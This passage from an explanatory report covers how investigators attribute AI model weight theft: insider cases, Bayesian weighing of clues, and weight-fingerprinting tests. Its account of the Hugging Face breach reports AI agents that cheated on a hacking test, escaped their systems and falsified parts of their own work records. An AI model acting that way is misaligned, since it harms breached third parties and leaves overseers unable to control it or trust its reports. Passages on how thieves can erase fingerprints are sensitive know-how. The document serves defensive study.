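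Knowing which model the intruder's agents ran on might not have helped either. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI that anyone can download. If the intruder's agents had also turned out to run on GLM-5.2, that would have been no evidence that the intruder was Chinese.

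OpenAI identified the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, though it at first thought it might be a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later its own monitoring raised an alert about unexpected behaviour by models it was testing, which did not then seem connected to the intrusion. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a hijacked account at another company. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same hijacked account. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a shorter version.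 On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including an unreleased one, had been responsible.

Each of these clues was weak alone. The agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where another hacker could have found them. The server's name might have belonged to another victim, or somebody might have planted it to embarrass OpenAI. The hijacked account belonged to someone uninvolved in the attack. Together the clues were convincing, mainly because the two companies had collected them separately. Hugging Face's public disclosure hadn't listed the stolen credentials, so a forger would have had to plant matching evidence in both companies' systems. OpenAI also had no reason to claim an attack it hadn't carried out.

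Hugging Face might have made the identification alone, since it had the server's name, but OpenAI's records made it quick. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts about test agents on 27 June and 5 July, before the intrusion began, and the company acknowledges that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Schneier, a security specialist, thinks there would have been "an international crisis" if the model had been a Chinese company's. For the five days between the two announcements, the public evidence fitted a Chinese attacker about as well as an American one. Anyone who accused Beijing then would have been wrong, though as far as is known nobody in government did. The case is a good argument against naming a state on technical evidence in the first week.

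### When the agent is the tool, and when it is the source

People used Claude as a tool in the espionage campaign, but nobody told the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face to attack it. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had not intended them to leave its systems. Investigators looking for a spy agency or criminal gang behind the breach would not have found one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, "strongly" believed that there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control across the early internet and led to the student's conviction.

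Investigators of a weight theft could face the same problem. If they found that an AI agent had copied the file, they would still have to establish whether someone had sent the agent or whether it had escaped from a test, perhaps at the developer itself. The largest file OpenAI mentions in its account of the incident was 731 megabytes. A two-terabyte model is about 2,700 times as large, but the agents were active for days, long enough to copy it at one gigabit per second.

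Whoever ran the AI agent would probably have the most useful records. If a thief used Claude or ChatGPT, Anthropic or OpenAI might still have the requests and account details. If the thief ran a downloadable model on private machines, no AI company would have logs. Investigators might still find records, because agents often log their own work, including their instructions, which human hackers seldom leave behind in writing. In a case from June 2026, researchers at OpenAnalysis examined a hacked computer on which the attacker had installed Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They recovered the session logs and prompts, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*.

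Relying on the operator's logs is awkward when the operator is also a suspect. If a developer's own agent had copied out the developer's weights, the developer would be the victim, the possible cause and the keeper of the evidence, and it might prefer to blame a foreign spy. OpenAI did let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work over six days at its offices. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the limits of the exercise. The data had small gaps, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, although the researchers thought they had noted every redaction important to their conclusions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had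 falsified parts of the record of what they had done.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Even so, investigators of a weight theft should check an agent's own account against records the agent could not reach. Hugging Face could do that in July because it had kept its own logs of the attack.

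## Telling an insider from an outsider

If a developer's logs show that an employee's account copied the weights, investigators quickly have a suspect, but it may be the wrong person. An intruder could have stolen the employee's password or taken control of the employee's laptop from another country. Even if the employee did copy the weights, investigators still don't know why. The employee might have acted alone, for a rival company or for a government, and the copying could look the same in each case.

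### What a login shows

A login record shows that somebody entered the right password and usually a second proof, such as a code from a phone. An intruder who has put malware on an employee's computer may need neither, because the intruder can wait for the employee to log in and then send commands through the open session. The server then records activity from the employee's account and computer at a plausible hour.

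Investigators can still check where the employee was. If the account was copying files while the employee was on a plane without the laptop, somebody else was probably using the account. They can also search the laptop for malware and for connections to unfamiliar servers, but an insider could deliberately infect the laptop and claim to be a victim. Badge records can be misleading too. Another employee scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while he was in China.

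Some people are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. When Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, it blamed a "rare" bug for letting a former employee who had joined OpenAI keep access to confidential information on Apple's servers for weeks after leaving, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). If that is right, the account was genuine but its user was no longer an insider. A spy hired under a false name does have permission to be there, but the personnel file doesn't show who they really are.

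### How investigators examine an insider

Investigators usually start with the access records. They list everyone who could open the weights file, then everyone who did, and then ask which of those people had a reason to. Access without a work reason is suspicious, especially if it began after an event that could explain it. For example, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships at Twitter, of acting as a Saudi agent. At a meeting in London, a Saudi official gave him a Hublot watch, which he later valued at $42,000 when he tried to sell it online. After the meeting he began repeatedly opening private information about several accounts, at least one of which belonged to an influential critic of the royal family, according to the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence in Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022).

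Companies also use software that learns what each employee normally does and raises an alert when that changes. It might flag an engineer who usually opens 20 files a day but has opened 2,000, or someone who has started working at night. Detecting theft this way is harder at an AI company than at a bank, because researchers change projects, work strange hours before a deadline and have good reasons to move very large files. A patient thief can also increase the copying a little each week until the software treats the new amount as normal.

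Physical evidence matters more in investigating insiders than hackers, who don't have to enter the building. If an employee carried the weights out on a drive, investigators would need to know which drives had been plugged into which machines, who had been in the room, and what the cameras had recorded.

None of this evidence identifies a sponsor. To find one, investigators look at money and contacts, and they generally need help from the police, because a company can't demand an employee's bank statements. Abouammo gained access to a Lebanese bank account in his father's name, and the Saudi official paid $100,000 into it. He brought the money to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions. After he left Twitter, another $100,000 arrived with a note apologising for the delay, and he asked whether the official wanted any more information. That exchange is much better evidence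 than the money alone, because it connects the payment to what he had been doing. A list of targets is also evidence of a sponsor, because a thief working alone has nobody to supply one. BusinessLIVE's *US trial begins of former Twitter staffer said to be a spy* (2022) reported that prosecutors told the jury the Saudis had given him "a shopping list of Twitter users".

Contacts that involve no money or instructions are much weaker evidence, because many AI researchers have family abroad, know officials from their home countries and get job offers from companies with government funding.

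The sponsor could also be a competitor. Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* describes a filing in which Apple accused Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who now runs OpenAI's hardware division, of moving tens of thousands of confidential files from his work laptop to a personal computer. Apple also alleges that he obscured the confidentiality markings on documents. The dispute concerns hardware and product plans and involves no government. OpenAI denies the allegations and has accused Apple of stealing its secrets. Apple says it learned many of the details through the exchange of evidence before trial. A developer that suspected a foreign intelligence service could hardly expect to get evidence that way.

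### Why most alarms are false

Spies are rare, so even good monitoring will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and that over a year its software flags 90 percent of the spies and one percent of everyone else. It would flag four or five spies and about 50 innocent employees, so roughly one alert in twelve would be right. If the software wrongly flagged one percent of staff every day, analysts would face about 50 false alerts a day and would probably start to ignore them.

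A further check helps if it relies on different evidence. Suppose analysts compare each flagged person's activity with badge records and project assignments, which clears 95 percent of the innocent employees and keeps 90 percent of the spies under suspicion. About four spies and two or three innocent people would remain, so about 60 percent of the remaining suspects would be spies. That would justify temporarily limiting someone's access to the weights, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing them and a worse one for telling the press that a foreign government had a spy in the company.

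Suspicion harms innocent people even if nobody accuses them publicly. A researcher who loses access to a project for a month may fall behind colleagues or leave for a competitor. If staff think that reporting a foreign job offer will put them under suspicion, they will stop doing so, and the company will lose one of its better sources of information about recruitment.

### The recording device at OpenAI

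In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and 35-year-old Saudi citizen. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has not begun.

OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company worked out that the device had been there since about 28 September. The room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to use it, according to an AP report in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company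 conference room* (2026).

That made him a suspect, but people often walk past meeting rooms. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed him going in and looking behind the television. A few days before the arrest, staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. OpenAI says its own AI models helped it understand the device and trace it to one employee, but it did not explain how in its statement.

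The camera worked because the owner of a hidden recorder has to come back for it, or at least might want to check on it. Someone who has copied a weights file has no reason to return. The closest equivalent is a decoy, one of RAND's measures for SL3. A developer can leave a convincing fake weights file where nobody has any reason to open it, and then check who has opened it.

OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or copying out model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since described mostly audio recordings. In a filing on 23 November, they wrote that his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he had apparently uploaded some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential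 document about a "strategic partnership" with another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the *Financial Times*, reports more than 160 hours of recordings. The recorder behind the television had been there for about two days, so it could have captured about 48 hours at most. If both accounts are right, most of the recordings came from earlier in the month or from another device, and OpenAI missed them for weeks.

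### Who, if anyone, the recordings were for

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They did not allege in the complaint that a government had sponsored him, or explain what he wanted the recordings for. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was less careful when he announced the arrest, promising to protect American technology "from foreign threats". Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment on 27 October did not add a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets.

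The evidence about Saudi Arabia comes mainly from prosecutors' arguments for keeping him in jail. He often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom and wrote that "Saudi needs you more than the US!" He agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares vested, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. His wife and baby left the day after the arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

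Prosecutors also say he asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. In August and September he was in touch with ministry officials, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted. The queries are probably the most suspicious evidence, because they connect his interest in private meetings at OpenAI to a particular government. But a man negotiating a job in Saudi Arabia might also have made them to learn what his future employers were discussing.

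Much of the rest has an ordinary explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, so Saudi officials would have wanted to meet him anyway. If anything, the royal's messages are evidence against espionage, since somebody running a spy at OpenAI would normally want him to stay there. The Greek site Dnews noted that prosecutors did not claim in their October filing that the royal had told Alfozan to plant the device.

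The equipment doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated", but Tom's Hardware identifies it as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a small, inexpensive hobbyist circuit board. Prosecutors say Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to turn it into an encrypted recorder. He also left it in a bag with his wallet. An intelligence service would probably have given its agent better equipment and trained him to avoid that mistake. But a service might also prefer cheap equipment that nobody could trace to it, or might have recruited him without training him.

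The prosecutors left the engineer's motive open. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his business prospects or help a foreign government, "or both", according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In mid-November they told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Within days they described the recordings as possible trade secrets.

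On 24 November magistrate judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. KQED's headline, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), calls him an alleged spy, although nobody has charged him with spying. KQED also captioned the footage of 5 October as showing him planting the device, which OpenAI had found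 five days earlier.

His lawyers say that he has no "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government, that he gave investigators access to his phone, and that he is an overly curious tinkerer. The dozens of recorded meetings, sorted by date and subject, make that explanation less plausible. But if he made the recordings for his own benefit, he would be guilty of the charge he faces without any Saudi involvement.

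The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. The judge is Vince Chhabria, who threw out Ding's espionage convictions. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he is already concerned that the defence is not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors have said they may bring more serious charges. If they do, the dates will matter as much as they did for Ding. An instruction or payment from a Saudi official before the September recordings would be strong evidence of a sponsor, much stronger than a job offer accepted afterwards.

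### The contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

An insider may work for a developer's supplier, where the developer can see much less of what staff do. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's computing environment. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. The intruders reportedly used the model but did not take its weights.

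The developer of a hosted model can cut off such access and may have a record of the requests, but it may struggle to establish who sent them. Far more people can send questions to a model than can open its weights file. If a request comes from a contractor's environment, the developer may see only the contractor's name. The sender could be one of the contractor's staff, a friend who borrowed a login, or a hacker who stole one. The contractor's own records might distinguish between them if it gives each employee a separate account and keeps the logs. Developers would do well to require both in their contracts, since they can't create the records afterwards.

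A contractor's access would matter more if it included the weights. A theft through that access would look like an insider's work to the developer and like a break-in to the contractor, and each company would have a reason to blame the other.

### A worked example

Investigators can combine several weak clues by asking how likely each one would be if a given suspect were guilty. Suppose somebody has copied a developer's weights and there are four possible culprits: an employee acting alone, an employee recruited by a state, an outside criminal, and a state's hackers working from outside. The numbers below are invented.

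The investigators start with rough odds based on past cases and the developer's defences. They then learn that the copy came from an employee's own machine. They judge that this would happen 60 percent of the time if an insider of either kind took the weights, 5 percent if a criminal did, and 20 percent if a state's hackers did, since the hackers might have taken over the machine. Later they find that a state-linked firm paid the employee. They expect such a payment in 40 percent of cases in which a state recruited the employee, and in 2 percent of other cases, where it would have an innocent explanation.

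| Suspect | Starting odds | Chance of copying from the employee's machine | Odds after that clue | Chance of finding the payment | Odds after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone insider | 35% | 0.6 | 57% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Insider recruited by a state | 15% | 0.6 | 24% | 0.4 | 87% |
| Outside criminal | 20% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Outside state hackers | 30% | 0.2 | 16% | 0.02 | 3% |
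| Either kind of state involvement | 45% | | 41% | | 89% |

To update the probabilities, the investigators multiply each suspect's starting probability by the chance of seeing the clue if that suspect were responsible. For the employee's machine, this gives 0.21 for the lone insider, 0.09 for the recruited insider, 0.01 for the criminal and 0.06 for the state's hackers. Dividing each result by their total, 0.37, gives the new probabilities, which for the lone insider is about 57 percent. The investigators then repeat the calculation for the payment, starting from the new probabilities.

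The evidence from the machine raises the chance that an insider was responsible from 50 percent to about 81 percent. But the chance that a state was behind the theft falls only slightly, from 45 percent to about 41 percent, because the evidence makes a recruited employee more likely and outside hackers less likely. Both kinds of insider would use the same laptop, so the machine can't help distinguish them. The payment does, and it raises the chance of state involvement to about 89 percent.

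On the scale that US intelligence analysts use, 89 percent counts as "very likely". That figure depends heavily on how rare innocent payments are. If 10 percent of employees in the other cases would also have received money from a state-linked firm, perhaps for consulting, the chance that a state recruited the employee falls from 87 percent to 56 percent. The total for state involvement falls to about 66 percent, which is only "likely". Investigators could check how common such payments are among the employee's colleagues, without assuming that any of them did anything wrong.

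The starting odds are also debatable. Someone as sure as Jacob Coxon that China already has spies at the leading laboratories would start with higher odds on the recruited insider. The calculation treats the two clues as independent, but state hackers trying to frame an employee might both use the laptop and arrange the payment.

A bigger weakness is that the table leaves out some suspects, who stay at zero probability however much evidence turns up. A state-linked firm might have bought the weights for its own business without telling its government. Accusing that government would then be wrong, even though the payment was real. The table also omits the developer's own AI agent, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without being told to.

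## Recognising a stolen model in someone else's hands

Evidence from the developer's side may never settle which suspect copied the weights, but investigators can also search for the copy. If another organisation is running the stolen model, or one built from it, investigators may be able to prove this even when the developer's logs are missing. They can look for a secret mark that the developer planted before the theft, or for accidental traits left over from training. Researchers call both of these fingerprints. Nearly all the experience with them comes from models that anyone can download, which are much easier to test than a model on a foreign government's computers.

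### The miqu leak

In late January 2024 a language model called miqu-1-70b appeared on the message board 4chan. According to The Decoder, it beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected the French company Mistral of quietly leaking it on purpose, while others suspected an employee or a customer. On 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He wrote that the leaked copy was of an old model built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had quantised the copy, storing each weight in fewer bits, and it carried a watermark.

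Outsiders could later check part of Mensch's account by comparing miqu's weights with those of Llama 2, as Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. If the two models had been unrelated, the chance of so close a match would have been less than one in 10<sup>307</sup>. Two other models of the same size and design showed no sign of a link to Llama 2.

The comparison confirmed what miqu was built from but could not show who had leaked it. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee and did not explain how Mistral had traced them. His statement could plausibly mean that Mistral had given each customer a copy with a different watermark, which would have identified the customer whose copy was leaked.

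### Marks planted before a theft

A developer can mark its model by training it to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret prompt, such as a string of random characters. If a suspect model gives the same answer to that prompt, it is very probably a copy or a descendant. The developer only needs to send the prompt to the suspect model, so this can work on a model offered through an app.

A different mark in each copy would also show which copy got out. A developer that never gives its weights to customers could still mark the copies at each cloud host differently. If a stolen model surfaced, the mark would show which host it came from, which would help when a developer and a contractor blame each other. The person who posted LLaMA left an identifier code in the files, but a more careful leaker could have deleted it. A mark inside the weights is harder to remove because the thief doesn't know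 the prompt that reveals it. However, a thief with two differently marked copies could compare them to see where they differ.

Before any dispute, a developer should deposit its secret prompts with someone both sides would trust. Otherwise, it could examine the suspect model and search for an odd prompt that both models happen to answer alike. It also needs many prompts, because an accused company can block any prompt it has seen.

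Thieves can also damage marks, even without meaning to, when they adapt a model for their own use. They might train it further, merge its weights with another model's, or compress it, for example by quantisation or by pruning, which removes less important parts of the model. Researchers usually measure a mark's survival as the share of secret prompts that still produce the planted answer.

*KinGuard* (2026) reports that further training on sets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples completely erased one older mark, Chain&Hash, and made another, IF-SFT, unreliable. Both also faded quickly when researchers merged a marked Llama 2 model with a model specialised in mathematics. KinGuard's own mark still worked almost 100 percent of the time in every mixture they tried.

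Other marks have different weak points:

- The mark in *FPEdit* (2025) survived quantisation almost perfectly, but grew weaker as the researchers merged in more of an unmarked model.
- ProFlingo, an older method, coped better with merging and further training than with pruning, according to *CTCC* (2025).
- Most of the marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived further training almost perfectly, and they also survived quantisation.

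These results probably make the newest marks look better than they are. Each paper reports that its own method does well, usually better than older ones, and the experiments are small. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) used 38,400 mathematics examples for further training in one of its tests. A company that had stolen a frontier model might train it on billions of words, and would know to look for marks. Merging is a particular worry because, as *EverTracer* (2025) points out, it can give the thief a more versatile model and erase the mark in the same step.

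### Traits that nobody planted

The test on miqu relied on the random numbers with which a developer normally begins training, so it did not need a planted mark. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. Each unit's position is therefore an accident of the random start. Further training changes the units but leaves them in their places.

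Zhu and colleagues turn this into a statistical test:

1. The null hypothesis, which the investigators try to reject, is that the two models began from independent random weights.
2. For each layer, a program pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match.
3. The test statistic is the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. If the models are unrelated, position 17 is as likely to pair with position 3,000 as with position 17, and the correlation will be close to zero. If one model came from the other, most units pair with their own position and the correlation is close to one.
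4. The program converts the correlation into a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

Counting every p-value below 0.05 as a match would wrongly match five percent of unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove this error rate mathematically. Their proof doesn't require trusting the accused company, but it assumes that the other developer, normally the accuser, used ordinary training methods. Investigators could set a far stricter threshold, because real matches have p-values far below 0.05. The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same design. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Meta originally used to train Llama 2.

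A thief can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the units, which doesn't make the model any worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer another version, which uses two sets of weights that a thief apparently has to shuffle in the same way. It checks whether both sets give the same pairing between the two models' units, whatever order the units are in. It still worked after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. They haven't proved that its error rate is correct, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models looked consistent with that.

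*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports good results from a smaller part of the model, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The method classified every pair correctly on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein also tried to hide a small Llama model's origin by adding random noise as large as the weights. The model's score on a general knowledge exam dropped from 54 to 26 percent, about what guessing would give. The measure of similarity still stayed above 99 percent of its maximum, so a thief who used noise to hide a model would ruin it before concealing its origin.

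Replacing the vocabulary hid a model's origin better, but only temporarily. Zhang and Goldstein discarded a small Qwen model's token table and trained a new one with different tokens. Their test on the table found no link to the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but it found one after 3.3 billion, with a p-value of 10<sup>-4750</sup>. They acknowledge that some other combinations of changes might escape detection.

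A p-value that small accounts only for coincidence. Testing the wrong file or making a programming error is far more likely than a chance match, so a court would want a second team to repeat the test. Both methods also count two models as related if they started from the same random weights. Two companies could in principle do this innocently by using the same published code and settings, but this is unlikely for frontier models with their own designs.

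Some natural traits are less durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two measures based on the weights fell clearly for some models after further training, while its own method gave a similarity close to 1 for all of them.

### Comparing answers

Investigators who don't have the suspect model's weights can compare its output with the original's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send both models the same random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word, and record how often the two choose the same first token. They then compare the suspect in the same way with control models, which are known not to be its parent.

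The null hypothesis for each control is that the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with that control. Investigators conclude that the suspect was derived from the parent only if they reject this hypothesis for every control. A standard correction for multiple tests keeps the total risk of a false positive from random sampling at or below five percent.

For example, a suspect model might give the same token as a stolen model on 400 of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest of ten controls on 300. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear about once in 700,000 tries, so the test would report a match. If the suspect had matched the stolen model on only 320 prompts, the gap would appear about one time in six, and the test would not report a match.

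Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the matches the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all real matches. When they already suspected a particular parent model, as a developer looking for its own stolen model would, almost every reported match was correct.

The test can be unreliable if the controls are poorly chosen. For example, if none of the controls is a medical model, two unrelated medical models may look as if one was derived from the other. On the larger and more varied of two sets of models, fewer than 10 percent of the reported matches were correct when the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls. Using more prompts doesn't solve this. Beyond about 1,000 prompts, the share of correct matches fell because the test began to pick up real similarities between unrelated models.

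The five percent limit therefore accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for similarities that come from shared training data. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin, and their largest models had four billion weights. A frontier developer's accusation against a competitor would fall far outside those conditions.

### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei had published Pangu's weights only days before. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleges "upcycling", meaning enlarging an existing model and then training it further. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote the paper, but zhangxinyue (2025) reports in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* that the author claimed to be a Korean student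 at the University of Costa Rica.

Each layer of these models has four attention matrices, large tables of weights that help the model relate words to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each matrix, which measures how widely its weights spread around their average. This gave four curves across the layers of each model. They rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's, where 1 would mean an identical shape. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

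Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that it had trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Huawei's published code contained an Alibaba copyright notice, which the accusers treated as further evidence. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and labelled it as the licence required. That is a reasonable answer, because a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. By 7 July Alibaba had not commented.

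Some Chinese commenters reasonably objected that the standard deviation is too crude to show that one model came from another. The method reduces each table of millions of weights to one number, so a model with 48 layers becomes 192 numbers. Two companies that used similar designs and training methods might get similar curves without sharing any weights. Yoon and colleagues compared only a dozen models in their main analysis and never estimated how often unrelated models would score as high as 0.927. They mention p-values, but the usual p-value for a correlation tests whether it is zero, and most pairs of models in their data had correlations well above zero.

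The method does have some support. It recognised several models whose makers had openly built them from others, including one that Alibaba had upcycled. Zhang and Goldstein later found it 99.6 percent accurate on a benchmark where their own method scored 100 percent. But they note that the benchmark doesn't include enlarged models, and Huawei was alleged to have enlarged Qwen.

Yoon and colleagues also went well beyond their evidence. They accused Huawei of possible "fabrication in technical reporting" and wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct, but a correlation between weights is not evidence of what any employee knew. They were also careless with figures, giving Huawei's claimed training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

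Huawei could have answered its accusers more convincingly by giving an independent expert saved copies of Pangu from early in training. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, whereas one built from Qwen's weights would have resembled Qwen from the start. Even if the accusers were right, nobody had broken into Alibaba, which had already published Qwen's weights, so the complaint would have been that Huawei misrepresented where its model came from.

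A dispute in 2024 ended much faster. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) reports that two Stanford students apologised on 3 June for failing to credit researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, after developers noticed how much the students' Llama3V resembled Tsinghua's MiniCPM. The students' admission settled the matter, but Zhang and Goldstein also describe a useful clue in how the models read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. A shared ability of that kind is persuasive because few developers would have had the right training data.

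### Distillation or theft

If a rival's model answers much like Claude, theft is only one possible explanation. The rival may have trained its own model on Claude's answers, as US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing. A model that introduces itself as Anthropic's assistant might have learned to do so from that training, or from Claude's answers posted on the internet. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models from different developers give nearly identical answers to many open-ended questions.

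Comparing weights is the best way to tell distillation from theft. A student model that starts from its own random weights does not inherit the teacher's arrangement of units, however well it imitates the teacher. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a student as independent. Secret prompts help too, because a student would probably learn the planted answer only if its training data included the prompt. A watermark in the wording of a model's answers is less useful, because a student can learn it from those answers.

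The developer's own records can also help distinguish theft from distillation. Distillation through an app or API takes a great many requests, as in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026. If a rival's model closely resembled Claude and Anthropic could find no such traffic, theft would become more plausible. But the rival could have bought its data from someone else or used a cloud host whose records Anthropic couldn't see.

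A thief could disguise a stolen model by distilling it on their own computers. The new model's weights would be unrelated to the original's, and the developer would have no record of the requests used to train it. The thief could then sell or publish the new model and destroy the stolen copy.

| How the suspect model was made | Weights match | Secret prompt works | Answers are unusually similar | Developer sees heavy traffic |
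|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, trained a little further | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Distilled through the developer's interface | No | Rarely | Often | Yes, unless resellers hide it |
| Distilled privately from stolen weights | No | Rarely | Often | No |
| Trained independently on similar data | No | No | Sometimes | No |

The last two rows are nearly the same, so the tests could easily miss a theft that the thief had hidden by distilling the model privately.

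### What a match leaves open

The most reliable tests require the suspect's model weights. A company that sells access to its model has no reason to hand over the weights, and an American court could hardly force a company in China to do so. An expert trusted by both sides could compare the two sets of weights without publishing either, but would also have to check that the company had supplied the model it actually uses. An intelligence service might get the weights by breaking in. Its government could then be almost certain of the match, but could not publish the evidence without revealing the break-in.

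If a government uses a stolen model only on its own closed networks, or a laboratory uses one privately to speed up its research, outsiders have no file to compare and no interface to query. These tests therefore catch thieves who publish or sell what they took, and a state is less likely than a criminal or an activist to do either.

The tests on weights also do not show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues note that their method cannot tell a descendant from a model that shares an ancestor. Miqu would match other models built from Llama 2 that Mistral had nothing to do with. A developer alleging theft would need dated records of its own training, and would have to show that the two models did not both start from the same public model.

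*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) helps when a suspect model may have several ancestors. Its method returns a list of candidates that contains every true relative with at least a chosen level of confidence. A company that had merged a stolen model with two public ones could not then explain away a match to the stolen model by pointing to the public ones.

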